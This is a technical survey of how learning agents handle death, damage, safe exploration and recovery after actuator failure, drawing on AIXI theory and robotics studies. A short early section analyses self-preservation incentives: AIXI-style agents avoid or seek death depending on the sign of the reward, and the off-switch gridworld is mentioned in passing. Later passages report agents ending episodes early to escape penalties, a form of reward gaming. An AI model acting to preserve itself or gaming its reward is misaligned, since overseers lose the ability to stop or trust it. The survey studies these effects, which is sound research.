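Martin, Everitt and Hutter proved in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the sign of the reward has the same effect on AIXI and related agents. AIXI is a theoretical agent, impossible to run on a real machine, that considers every environment a computer program could describe and gives simpler ones more weight. Some of these programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1, which makes the distribution a semimeasure.

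Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of death, meaning that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. After history h and action a, this chance is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)

Here ν(e | h, a) is the probability that the agent next receives e, an observation and a reward. If the agent assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 to the only two possible values of e, the remaining 0.1 is its chance of death.

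One could instead send the missing probability to a death state that the agent can never leave and where the reward is 0 at every step. By Theorem 5, every policy has the same value with or without this state, because a history that stops adds nothing more to the expected return and one that continues in the death state adds only zeros. The agent can therefore take death into account without explicitly representing it.

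The next two theorems concern an agent that knows its true environment. Both hold when rewards are bounded and at least one available action has a nonzero value.

- If all rewards are zero or more, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death (Theorem 7).
- If all rewards are negative and some action leads to certain immediate death, the agent takes such an action (Theorem 8).

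Both results follow from death being worth exactly 0. In Theorem 7, some other action is worth more than 0, and in Theorem 8, every way of surviving is worth less. Shifting all rewards from a scale of 0 to 1 down to a scale of −1 to 0 would turn death from the worst outcome into the best. If the environment had an explicit death state and its reward were shifted too, the agent's choices would not change.

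Theorem 7 does not cover risks short of certain death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give an example in which a safe action earns 1 and a risky one earns 2 but has a 50% chance of killing the agent before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. Always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. But if the risky action earned 4, always taking it would be worth 4/3, and the agent would accept a 50% chance of death at every step.

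Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety mechanism, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. The mechanism also depends on destruction having a value of 0 to the agent. This isn't the case for being stopped in the off-switch gridworld, where a stopped agent keeps losing a point per step.

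### Why survivors become more confident

AIXI does not know its environment and has to learn about its chance of death from experience. But it can never observe its own death, so all its evidence comes from steps it survived.

Suppose an agent initially considers it equally likely that its environment is safe or that it is risky, with a 10% chance of the agent dying at every step. After the agent survives n steps, the odds of risky to safe are 0.9ⁿ to 1. After 20 steps, the agent gives the risky environment a probability of about 11%. Its estimate of the chance of dying on the next step has fallen from 5% to 1.1%, but the actual chance is still 10% if the environment is risky.

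The agent has applied the rules of probability correctly, since survival is evidence of safety. If 100 such agents entered the risky environment, about 12 would survive 20 steps, and all 12 would be equally overconfident. An engineer who counted the losses could estimate the true risk, but the survivors could not learn it from their own histories.

Theorem 10 generalizes this. It compares the true, risky environment with a safe version that has the same observations but spreads the missing probability over them. As the agent survives, its belief in the risky version relative to the safe one never rises, and it falls whenever the agent survives a real risk of death. The theorem holds for any Bayesian agent whose hypotheses include both versions. Theorem 11 shows that AIXI's estimate of its chance of death tends to zero if the true environment is computable. This result depends on how AIXI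 weights hypotheses by simplicity.

The growing confidence applies only to the actions the agent takes. If one action is always safe and another means jumping off a cliff, AIXI never jumps. It learns nothing about the cliff from its safe steps, so it can go on believing that a jump would kill it.

Ordinary damage does not create this bias if the agent keeps running and can observe the fault, because it can learn from the loss. Training with resets also differs from a single life, because a simulated robot may fall thousands of times and its learner records every fall. Martin and colleagues warn that agents people can build may behave differently from the ones in their theorems.

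### Missing probability as ignorance

When a hypothesis stops making predictions, Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, rather than as the chance that the agent dies. They know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death. Under their proposal, the agent considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible futures and values each policy by its worst case. They calculate this value with a Choquet integral, which generalises expected value to non-additive probabilities.

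If there are finitely many possible rewards, none is negative, and one is 0, the worst future gives a reward of 0 forever. That future has the same value as death, so the value function does not change, and an agent that knows its environment still avoids certain loss of all predictions.

The results can differ when rewards are negative, because the worst future then gives the lowest possible reward forever. The agent therefore no longer has a reason to seek the point where predictions stop. Adding a constant to every reward also no longer has an effect, because it raises or lowers the value of the worst future along with everything else.

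Worst-case reasoning does not always make the agent more cautious. In the example with the safe and risky actions, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the agent still receives a reward of 1 per step in the worst future after predictions stop. Counting that reward raises the value of always taking the risk from 2/3 to 4/3, while playing safe is still worth 1. The agent therefore takes the risk if it treats the missing probability as ignorance, although it would play safe if it treated it as death.

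Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and do not claim that ignorance alone justifies planning for the worst case. Their proposal changes how the agent values missing probability but not how it updates its beliefs, so Theorem 10 still holds.

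## Penalties for damage, and damage done by exploration

An agent may be unable to foresee the reward it will lose if it is damaged. A low discount factor, a reset before the next episode, or a missing sensor can hide the loss. The designer can then add a penalty at the moment of damage, and the agent learns from this penalty as it does from any other reward.

### Setting the penalty

Suppose a task earns 10, each attempt has a 2% chance of causing damage, and doing nothing earns 0. If the penalty for damage is P, an attempt is worth 10 − 0.02P on average. The agent attempts the task if P is below 500, which is the reward divided by the probability of damage, and does nothing if P is higher. An engineer who overestimates that probability by a factor of ten will calculate a threshold of 50 instead.

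The penalty is more useful if the agent has a gentler way to work. Suppose a careful method earns 8 and has a 0.5% chance of causing damage, so its expected reward is 8 − 0.005P. The fast method is then best if P is below about 133, the careful method is best between about 133 and 1,600, and doing nothing is best above 1,600.

A natural choice for P is the cost of the damage, in the same units as the reward, minus any part that the agent's values already include. Suppose a breakdown costs 300 in parts and 150 in lost work, and the agent's values already include the lost work. The penalty should then be 300. In the 2% task, the total cost of 450 leaves an attempt worth 1. A penalty of 450 would count the lost work twice and raise the total to 600, and the agent would stop attempting the task.

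Penalizing an agent for causing damage does not teach it to cope with damage. When the log records executed actions, Q-learning assigns forcing the parcel robot's arm a value 4 points higher than careful carrying, so a penalty of more than 4 points for forcing the arm makes the robot carry carefully. But if an accident damages the arm, the robot will still command lifts that mostly fail.

Large, rare penalties are also hard to learn from. In the 2% task, about 36% of agents would get through 50 attempts without damage, and their estimates would still be 10. When damage happens, an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers its estimate from 10 to 10 − 0.1P. If P is above 100, a single accident pushes the estimate below 0 and the agent stops, even though attempts are worthwhile for any P up to 500. The agent then collects little evidence to correct its estimate, so it may keep avoiding the task.

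### Penalties for wear and torque

A penalty for wear or torque gives the agent feedback at every step instead of only after an accident. For example, researchers often test algorithms on the Gymnasium Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Its reward includes a penalty for large actions and an optional one for large contact forces (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026, *The Open Ant*).

Such penalties can shift strain from one part to another. Suppose two joints must produce a combined torque of 10, and the penalty is the sum of the squared commands. Two healthy joints produce 5 each. If one joint's health falls to 0.6, it produces only 60% of the torque commanded, and the penalty is lowest when the agent commands about 4.4 from the weak joint and 7.4 from the healthy one. The weak joint then produces only 2.6, and the healthy joint produces almost 50% more than before. If the designer penalises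 squared executed torques instead, each joint produces 5 again, but the agent has to command 8.3 from the weak one. The better penalty depends on whether the weak part wears out from the current its motor draws or from the force it transmits.

The penalty also needs to match the way a part fails. Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning*, studied Leo, a two-legged walking robot at TU Delft. Leo's gear teeth suffer when the torque changes direction, because they cross a small gap and strike the neighbouring teeth. The study estimates the fatigue J of a gear by adding up these reversals:

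J = Σ 1 / (45 Nₖ)

Here Nₖ is the number of full stress cycles a tooth can survive at the torque of reversal k, and 45 is the number of teeth that share the load. The gear is expected to fail when J reaches 1. A steady torque adds nothing to J, but a penalty for squared torque would lower the reward at every step. A designer could instead set the penalty for each reversal to the fatigue it causes multiplied by the price of a gearbox. The penalties would then add up to the price of a new gearbox by the time the old one was due to fail.

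### Limits on expected damage

Designers who find it hard to choose a penalty for damage can instead limit how often it happens. A constrained Markov decision process gives the agent a damage cost as well as a reward. The best policy has the highest expected reward R(π) among those whose expected cost C(π) is at most a limit d. If the cost is 1 when the agent first enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, the expected total cost is the probability of failure.

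A common way to solve the problem uses the Lagrangian, which combines the two quantities:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ [ C(π) − d ]

The multiplier λ is an adjustable penalty that cannot fall below 0. The learner improves its policy for the current λ, then raises λ if the damage exceeded the limit or lowers it if the damage stayed below it.

Suppose the limit in the 2% task is one accident per 100 opportunities. The best policy then attempts the task half the time and earns 5 on average. The matching λ is 500, the threshold penalty from before. At this value, attempting the task and doing nothing are equally good, and the limit determines how often the agent attempts it. A fixed penalty of 500 would leave that frequency undetermined.

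The agent can do a lot of damage while the learner is finding λ. Suppose λ starts at 0, and after every 100 opportunities the learner raises it by 1,000 times the excess over the limit. The agent attempts the task every time, so its damage rate is 0.02, the excess is 0.01, and λ rises by 10. λ reaches 500 after 50 updates, by which time the agent has caused about 100 accidents. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, point out that Lagrangian methods eventually produce a safe policy but do not guarantee safety during training. They also describe these methods as numerically unstable.

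Their alternative, SAILR, relies on a backup policy that is already safe. If the agent proposes an action that is too risky compared with the backup policy, the backup takes over. In the agent's training data, the episode ends there with a reward of −1, so an ordinary algorithm such as PPO can learn from the data without a multiplier.

After training, the agent runs without the backup. Its probability of failure is at most ε higher than the backup's, where ε is the error left by imperfect learning. With rewards between 0 and 1, its return falls short of the best safe policy's by at most 2p/(1 − γ) + ε, where p is the probability that the backup would have interrupted that policy. At γ = 0.99, the maximum return is 100, and the first term is 2 if p is 1% and 40 if p is 20%. The performance guarantee is useful only if the backup would rarely interrupt the best safe policy. In simulated robot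 tasks, SAILR led to far fewer safety violations during training than standard constrained methods did.

### Learned danger signals

An agent with a neural network can forget that an action is dangerous. Training the network on other states can change its estimate for a damaging action, whereas an entry in a table stays the same until the agent tries that action again. DQN learns from a replay buffer, a memory of past experience that usually holds only recent steps. Once the agent has avoided an accident for long enough, the buffer no longer contains examples of it. The estimates can then drift until the agent repeats the mistake, however large the original penalty was.

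Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, showed this with a simple game called Adventure Seeker. A player moves left or right on a hill, earns more reward higher up, and falls off if it goes too far in either direction. DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill, but with more training it went back to always moving right and falling off.

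Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts the probability F(s) that state s will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the program stores the states just before it in a danger buffer and the earlier states in a safe buffer. It trains the second network on equal numbers of examples from both. The danger buffer is never emptied, which is practical because catastrophes are rare. The Q-learning target becomes:

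r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here λ, a fixed fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. (The paper's formula omits γ.) The penalty for entering a catastrophic state is the full λ. The agent therefore starts to receive a penalty some steps before the danger, and this penalty remains after the accident has left the replay buffer.

According to the first theorem, this penalty lowers the new policy's average reward per step by at most λε if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in the danger zone with probability at most ε. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005. In Adventure Seeker, however, λ was 40, so the bound is informative only if the best policy is in the danger zone less than 2.5% of the time.

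The second theorem covers errors in the fear network. Its bound on the reward lost to these errors is inversely proportional to the number of training examples, but the proof includes a constant of 3,200. For a network with a complexity measure (VC dimension) of 100 and λ = 0.5, bringing the bound below 1, the largest possible loss, would take at least 160,000 examples. The theorem is therefore little use for deciding how much data a real robot needs.

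In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, some runs with a short fear radius survived for millions of steps, but in others the warning came only five moves before failure, too late to recover. The researchers then used a radius of 20. Replaying catastrophes to DQN more often, without the fear network, did not help.

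In the Atari games *Asteroids* and *Seaquest*, the agent with intrinsic fear earned more reward than DQN. It lost fewer lives than DQN in *Asteroids* but lost them at about the same rate in *Seaquest*. In *Freeway*, it learned to score, whereas DQN never did in the time available. The method can prevent a robot from repeating an accident, but it can't prevent the first one because it needs past catastrophes to learn from.

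More recent work tries to teach agents about danger without their having an accident. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) gave a network 38 short image sequences that ended in danger and 38 that did not. The network then penalised an agent whenever the agent's recent observations resembled the dangerous sequences closely enough. In the test environment, a simulated walk along a pavement, a fatal mistake ended the episode without any other penalty.

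An agent trained with PPO and no fear signal survived for an average of 115.1 steps out of a maximum of 150. With the new signal at a medium threshold, it survived for 135.4. An older signal based on single images cut survival to 60.8 steps. That signal never fell to zero, so each extra step slightly reduced the agent's reward, and the agent did better by ending the episode early. The average task reward was close to zero in all the PPO versions, so the agent survived longer with the new signal but did not learn to do the task.

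False alarms could create the same incentive in intrinsic fear. Suppose the network always predicts at least a 2% chance of catastrophe. If we ignore discounting and other rewards, the penalty is at least 0.02λ for each step and λ for a catastrophe, so the agent would gain by causing the catastrophe if more than 50 steps remained.

### Damage during exploration

Leike and colleagues used the island gridworld to test whether agents could learn without breaking the robot they controlled. The robot has to reach a goal on an island, and entering the water breaks it and ends the episode. The agents could observe their distance from the water, and the researchers wanted them to keep that distance above zero even while learning.

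Both A2C and Rainbow learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. Neither algorithm has a way to use the distance to the water as a constraint. Rainbow reduced its exploration rate from 100% to 1% over 900,000 steps, so about half of its moves in that period were random. The agent also lost a point for every step, so until it found the goal, it lost fewer points by entering the water early than by wandering until time ran out.

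Random exploration also damages real machines. If Leo doesn't first learn from a hand-written controller, its gearboxes last only about five minutes of learning. Koryakovskiy and colleagues therefore compared nine exploration methods in a simulation of Leo, with 50 runs each. The learner was Sarsa with eligibility traces, which spread each correction over recent steps. The table gives the averages for seven of the methods.

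| Exploration method | How it chooses actions | Gear fatigue | Falls | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | Always the best-valued action | 68.68 | 1,984 | 1,908 |
| ε-greedy | A random action 5% of the time | 79.13 | 3,529 | 2,109 |
| OU | Best-valued action plus slowly drifting noise | 58.27 | 15,919 | 3,501 |
| PADA | Only actions within one voltage level of the last one | 1.86 | 5,099 | 1,824 |
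| PADA-2 | Only actions within two voltage levels | 4.92 | 2,962 | 1,930 |
| ε-PADA | Limits only the random actions to one level | 55.47 | 2,478 | 2,193 |
| OU-PADA | Drifting noise added to an action within one level | 2.94 | 12,435 | 2,811 |

The fatigue figure is roughly the number of gears the robot would wear out during training. Ornstein-Uhlenbeck (OU) noise gave the highest return but also the most falls, about eight times as many as the greedy method. With Previous Action-Dependent Action (PADA), the robot would wear out about two gears, compared with 79 with ε-greedy, but it still fell more than 5,000 times.

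Most of the gear wear came from abrupt changes between one greedy action and the next, rather than from random actions. The greedy method takes no random actions, yet it wore out about 69 gears. Limiting only the random actions, as ε-PADA does, barely helped compared with limiting every action. Training did not solve the wear problem because the reward was for fast, energy-efficient walking and did not include gear wear. The greedy learner's final gait would destroy a gear in about 13 minutes on average, compared with almost 12 hours for PADA.

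Koryakovskiy and colleagues suggest that PADA causes falls because a robot sometimes needs to reverse a motor quickly to regain its balance. Leo's controller sets the motor to one of seven voltage levels about 30 times a second. Under PADA, a full reversal takes six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. With PADA-2, it takes half that time, and the robot fell about 40% less often than under PADA.

The best compromise depends on how much damage a fall does compared with wearing out a gear. If only falls and gear wear are counted, PADA does the least damage when that ratio is below about 1/700, PADA-2 is best from there up to about 1/15, and the greedy method is best above that. The 1/15 threshold is uncertain because gear wear under the greedy method varied widely between runs. The fatigue measure leaves out the force of each footstep. The gait learned with OU noise swung the foot at 0.87 metres per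 second just before it landed, compared with 0.66 for ε-greedy, so it probably did more damage than measured.

### Learning with fewer failures on real robots

Recent methods often start from demonstrations, so the robot has a reasonable policy before it explores. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach with a Franka robot arm. It aims to reduce failures that need human help, such as breaking a fragile object, knocking something out of reach, or damaging the arm.

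Before the robot practised, researchers trained one policy to do the task and another to recover from dangerous situations. They also trained a model to predict the next few steps, using examples that included failures. During practice, the recovery policy took over whenever the predicted risk was above a limit. Across three real-world tasks, this reduced failures by 73.1% and improved performance by 11.3% on average. However, someone has to provide the examples of failure first.

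Li and colleagues also argue mathematically that recovery actions speed up learning. The proof assumes that safe actions have a higher expected advantage than risky ones. In the 2% task without a penalty, risky actions have the higher expected advantage, because attempting the task earns 10 and doing nothing earns 0. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof, at least for tasks where risky actions earn more.

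Simpler safeguards can also work. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses fixed geometric rules to keep the robot safe, and replays part of a successful demonstration when the robot gets stuck. The paper claims this is about as safe as more complex shields and constrained methods. Geometric rules are well suited to preventing collisions, but they would not detect a gear wearing out from rapid reversals.

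Another option is to build a robot that can survive exploration. Lupu and colleagues built a physical version of the Ant that learned to walk in about an hour, using either a version of Sarsa or soft actor-critic. They rewarded it only for progress, with no penalty for force or wear. The robot has metal gears and 3D-printed parts that are easy to replace, and its components cost about $2,200. A $500 version has motors with plastic gears, which wear out and overheat more easily.

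Robots can also store what they learn from an accident as an explicit rule. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), an agent that writes its own control programs swung a robot's base into a cabinet. Before every later move, it checked the area the base would sweep. When another robot's elbow hit a camera, the agent restricted the arm to natural postures and kept it away from the cameras. A stored rule avoids the forgetting that affects DQN, but a rule this broad may also exclude safe and useful movements.

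## Relearning after an actuator fails

Penalties and safeguards make damage rarer, but actuators still fail, and the agent then has to act on values it learned before the failure. As in the parcel example, it may keep repeating a movement that now earns little reward. This lasts much longer if the agent averages all its experience than if it uses a constant learning rate.

### Why old values mislead

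Suppose an agent has taken one action 1,000 times and earned 10 each time. A motor then fails, and the same action earns only 2. A second action earns 6. Each action ends the episode, and the log records commands.

With a learning rate of one over the number of visits, the entry after n more visits is

(1,000 × 10 + 2n) / (1,000 + n)

This is exactly 6 when n is 1,000, so the agent needs 1,001 further visits before it switches. Each visit costs it 4 points compared with the second action, or about 4,000 points in total. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the entry after n more visits is

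2 + 8 × 0.9ⁿ

The estimated value is 6.25 after six visits and 5.83 after seven, so the agent switches after seven visits and loses 28 points. An agent that averages all its past rewards adapts more slowly the more experience it has before the fault. With 10,000 visits before the fault, it would need more than 10,000 afterwards to switch.

While the robot is healthy, a constant rate makes the estimate noisier. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 5, the average of 1,000 rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.16, compared with about 1.1 for an estimate with a constant rate of 0.1. A rate of 0.01 reduces this to 0.35, but the agent then needs 69 visits to switch. An engineer who can detect the fault could avoid this trade-off between noise and speed by averaging until the fault occurs and then restarting the visit count.

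A policy trained before a fault can perform much worse after it. In *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation*, You, Shamsi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on healthy simulated Go1 robots, which have four legs, and then removed at least half the available torque from two of the twelve actuators. Without retraining, the average return fell from 33.88 to 16.89, and the robot stayed upright in 69% of episodes, down from 100%. Outdated behaviour probably explains only part of this loss. The same kind of network scored 19.98 when its training included such faults, and the best design in the study scored 22.40, so much of the lost reward may be unattainable for a robot with two weak joints.

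### Old data and networks that stop learning

After an actuator fails, most of the records in the agent's replay buffer come from the intact body, so training on them can preserve old value estimates even if the learning rate is high. DQN had the opposite problem in Adventure Seeker, where it forgot the accidents because its buffer no longer held them.

Suppose the buffer holds 100,000 records of the failed action, each with a reward of 10. Each new attempt earns 2 and replaces the oldest record. A network that trains on random samples learns roughly the average reward in the buffer, which falls to 6 only after 50,000 attempts, or about 42 minutes at 20 attempts a second. With a million records, it takes about 7 hours. A higher learning rate doesn't help, because the network would only learn the outdated average faster.

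In longer tasks, Q-learning recalculates part of each target because it takes the value of the next state from the current network. But the stored reward and next state still describe what the intact robot achieved. An engineer can empty the buffer after a fault, which also discards valid records about the healthy joints. If the state includes each joint's condition, the old records can stay, because they correctly describe the intact robot and become useful again after a repair.

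Neural networks can also lose some of their ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause involves a common type of unit whose output is max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. If long training pushes z below 0 for every input the robot meets, the unit always outputs 0, even after a small change to its weights. The gradient for those weights is then 0, so further training doesn't change them. Growing weights can have a similar effect in networks that rescale their internal signals, because an update of a given size changes the output less when the weights are larger. A table avoids both problems because, with a constant learning rate, an entry is as easy to change after a million visits as after ten.

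Resetting a network's inactive units restores some of its plasticity, or ability to learn, but resetting larger parts of the network also erases useful knowledge. It is unclear how much the loss of plasticity slows recovery from actuator faults in practice, because the fastest recovery methods do not retrain an old policy network.

### Revising a model of the body

Recovery methods try to keep the number of physical trials low. Josh Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover could not make hundreds of thousands of attempts, because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff. In 2006 he, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated a robot that needed only 16 test movements to revise a model of its own body. It had four legs, eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, and the method worked as follows:

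1. The robot makes a movement and records how its body tilts.
2. A search program builds 15 candidate models of the body that could explain the recorded tilts.
3. The program finds a movement for which the candidates predict very different tilts, and the robot makes that movement.
4. After 16 rounds, the program takes the most accurate model and searches in simulation for a gait that moves it forward. The robot then walks with that gait.

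The robot needs fewer trials if it chooses movements for which its candidate models predict different results. If a model with a short front leg predicts a strong tilt and another predicts that the body will stay level, a single movement can rule one of them out.

The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The program started again from its best earlier model and could change only the limb lengths, so it could not have represented a jammed joint. Over 30 runs, its estimate of the damaged leg's length was off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 4.6 cm and 5.6 cm for two versions that used random movements. The robot could move forward again, but the experiment measured the model's accuracy, not how long recovery took or how much of its old speed the robot regained.

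Newer systems handle more severe damage. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) describes a six-legged robot with 24 joints that recovers from the loss of one or two legs. Its algorithm first finds a stepping order for the remaining legs, then optimises each leg's path. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) argues that self-modelling can cope with very large changes, whereas methods that adapt the controller directly often work only if the damaged robot still resembles the simulation from before the damage.

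The model's accuracy depends on the measurements used to build it. Some robots now use cameras to model their bodies. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra, 2025) found that blur and image noise harmed damage recovery, and that cleaning the images brought performance back close to normal.

A robot can also estimate its body's condition while it walks, without stopping for test movements. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026), researchers restricted three joints in the front right leg of a real four-legged robot. Using these estimates, the robot kept that leg on the ground as a crutch and swung the other front leg forward. The robot failed without adaptation, and the adaptive version also failed occasionally in the most extreme conditions.

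### Searching a stored repertoire

A robot can skip diagnosing the failure if it already has many ways to move and can quickly find one that still works. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested this method, which they call Intelligent Trial and Error, on a six-legged robot with 18 motors.

Before the robot is deployed, a program fills a map with gaits. Each of the map's six dimensions is the share of time that one leg spends on the ground, rounded to one of five values, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The program starts with 400 random gaits. It then repeatedly picks a gait from the map, changes it at random, simulates the new gait on an intact robot, and keeps it if its cell is empty or holds a slower gait. After 40 million rounds, which took about two weeks on one computer, the map held about 13,000 gaits.

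When the robot's performance drops by an amount that the user has set, it starts testing gaits from the map. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty, corrects the simulated speeds. After one test, ignoring a tiny allowance for noise, the new prediction for gait x is

μ(x) = P(x) + k(x, x₁) [ measured speed of x₁ − P(x₁) ]

Here P is the simulated speed, x₁ is the tested gait, and k measures how similar the two gaits are. With the paper's settings, k is about 0.75 if the fraction of time one leg spends on the ground differs by 0.25, and about 0.06 if one leg is always on the ground in one gait and never in the other.

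Suppose a gait with a simulated speed of 0.30 metres per second reaches only 0.05 on the damaged robot. The predicted speed of a similar gait then falls from 0.28 to about 0.09, while that of a gait that never uses the broken leg falls only from 0.25 to 0.23. The robot therefore tries the gait that avoids the broken leg next, even though its predicted speed was lower before the fault. A single trial updates the predictions for many untested gaits, whereas an update to an ordinary table changes only one entry. The search also adds a small bonus for uncertainty, and it stops when the best measured speed reaches 90% of the best speed still predicted.

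The table gives median speeds in metres per second for four kinds of damage. Across all four, the median search took 66 seconds and 8 trials. An ordinary hand-designed gait reached 0.24 metres per second on the intact robot, and the search found gaits that reached 0.32.

| Damage | Hand-designed gait | After the search | Share of the 0.32 reached when intact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 | 75% |
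| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 | 69% |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 | 53% |

After losing a spring, the soft robot in *Adaptive and Resilient Soft Tensegrity Robots*, another older experiment, relearned to move in just 30 trials. It regained a similar share of its speed, reaching 6.5 cm per second instead of 11.5.

The map no longer has to come from a simulation. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) had a real four-legged A1 robot build its own repertoire from five hours of movement. Their method beat the alternatives in three of five real damage cases, though with only two runs each. In simulation, it did well when upper-leg joints failed, but when whole legs failed, a method that had learned just eight near-optimal gaits did better, so a larger repertoire is not always more useful.

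Short trials can also lead a robot to pick the wrong gait. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) simulates a six-legged robot that tests gaits for 0.75 seconds at a time, starting each test from wherever the last one left it. Kim's method uses earlier simulations, in which each gait ran repeatedly, to predict how a gait will hold up over longer use. Across 108 tasks, it scored 0.106 higher on a quality scale from 0 to 1 than a search modelled on Cully and colleagues' method, and 0.086 higher than a robot that kept its old gait. The Cully-style search therefore scored about 0.02 lower than not adapting at all. That gap is small, and Kim's comparison used only 24 gaits and did not exactly copy the original method, but it suggests that a badly guided search can be no better than carrying on as before. *Nine Trials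 to Recover* (2026), a benchmark for soft robots with no stored repertoire, guards against this by keeping the old gait as a fallback.

### Learning a model that updates in a few steps

A robot could adapt without any separate search if its model of movement corrected itself as it moved. Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network for this purpose. The network predicts the next state from the current state and the command. Training looks for starting weights θ from which one correction, based on the last M steps, improves the predictions for the following K steps:

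θ′ = θ − ψ ∇ error(last M steps)

Here ∇ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and ψ sets the size of the correction. Training evaluates θ by the error θ′ makes on the next K steps. Researchers call this meta-learning because the method learns how to learn.

Suppose a model with a single weight, h, predicts that a joint moves by h × command. The weight starts at 1, but a command of 1 now produces a movement of 0.6. If the error is half the squared difference, one correction with ψ = 0.9 changes h to 0.64, while ψ = 0.01 changes it only to 0.996. In a large network, a correction big enough to be useful could easily spoil other predictions, but meta-training finds starting weights from which such a correction usually doesn't spoil them.

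At every step, the robot corrects the model, simulates many sequences of commands, and carries out the first command of the sequence with the highest predicted reward. It then resets the model to its original weights θ. This keeps old corrections from building up, but the robot has to rediscover the fault from its recent steps each time.

The physical test used a small six-legged robot with one motor for the three legs on each side. It had trained for about 30 minutes on each of carpet, styrofoam and turf, always with all its legs. After it lost a leg, the meta-learned model adapted in less than a second, and the robot followed its target path much more closely than it did with an ordinary model. The paper reports this result as a plotted path, not as a percentage of the robot's earlier performance. In simulation, a four-legged robot lost the use of a leg mid-run. The meta-learned model earned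 more reward than one trained with unlimited data from that test environment, probably because a single fixed model had to cover both the healthy and the damaged phases.

Some recent policies adapt quickly without changing any weights after training. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) used PPO to train one policy on a huge variety of randomly generated simulated robots. Its memory can reach back about 18 seconds and continues across falls, so the policy can use a failed attempt to improve the next one. On a real robot with a locked knee, it switched to walking on the other three legs, although its training had not included locked knees. When the researchers locked another robot's wheels, that robot began to walk. Other policies train on simulated faults directly. In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025), a physical robot with such a policy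 kept moving after amputations.

### When the old goal is out of reach

These methods learn from what the robot commanded and what happened next, so they all distinguish a failed movement from one the robot never tried. But they all keep the old goal. The 2006 robot searched for a gait that moved its revised model forward, and Cully and colleagues measured distance covered in five seconds both before and after the damage. Nagabandi and colleagues passed the same reward function to the planner. LocoFormer's policy uses rewards only during training, so its weights still reflect the old objective.

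Suppose a robot must cross a 10-metre road in 40 seconds, which requires a speed of 0.25 metres per second. With two legs missing, Cully and colleagues' robot typically reached 0.17 metres per second, so it would need about 59 seconds. The search for a new gait would still end normally, because its stopping rule compares the best measured speed with the best predicted speed, and the predictions fall as tests fail. The search can therefore find the best available gait without any warning that it is too slow for the crossing.

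The map contains most of the information needed for a better check. If even optimistic predictions for every gait are below 0.25, the robot probably can't cross in time with any stored gait. It might still be able to crawl in a suitable way that the map left out because it was slow on an intact body. An accurate revised body model could support a similar check before the robot takes a step. The meta-learned planner is less suited to this because it looked only 15 steps ahead in the simulated tests and always selects the best sequence it finds, however poor. Kim's method stops searching when results are bad enough, but it then runs the best gait found so far instead of giving up the task.

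A designer can add an action for giving up, such as stopping to call for help, and assign it a reward. If the call is worth 3, an agent should make it when every other action earns less. But outdated value estimates can delay this decision too. If the only alternative to calling for help is the action whose reward fell from 10 to 2, an agent with a constant learning rate of 0.1 calls after 20 failures, while one that averages all its past rewards, including those from 1,000 earlier successes, needs more than 7,000.

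## Avoidance that lasts after its cause has gone

A learning agent may earn many low rewards before it stops using a broken joint. After a repair, it can lose far more reward because it no longer uses the joint and so gets no evidence that the joint works again.

### Four kinds of avoidance

A robot that never forces its arm avoids real damage. This avoidance is justified, and a designer wants it to last as long as the danger does.

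A robot can also stop using a joint that still partly works. Suppose one knee of a four-legged robot has lost 40% of its strength, so the usual command no longer moves the leg far enough. The robot gets little reward when it uses that leg and starts walking on the other three, although a larger command would have let it use all four.

A robot sometimes avoids the place where it was damaged, or a person who was nearby, even though neither caused the damage. If a gearbox fails while the robot is crossing a loading bay, the estimated value of entering the bay falls, even if the gearbox would have failed anywhere.

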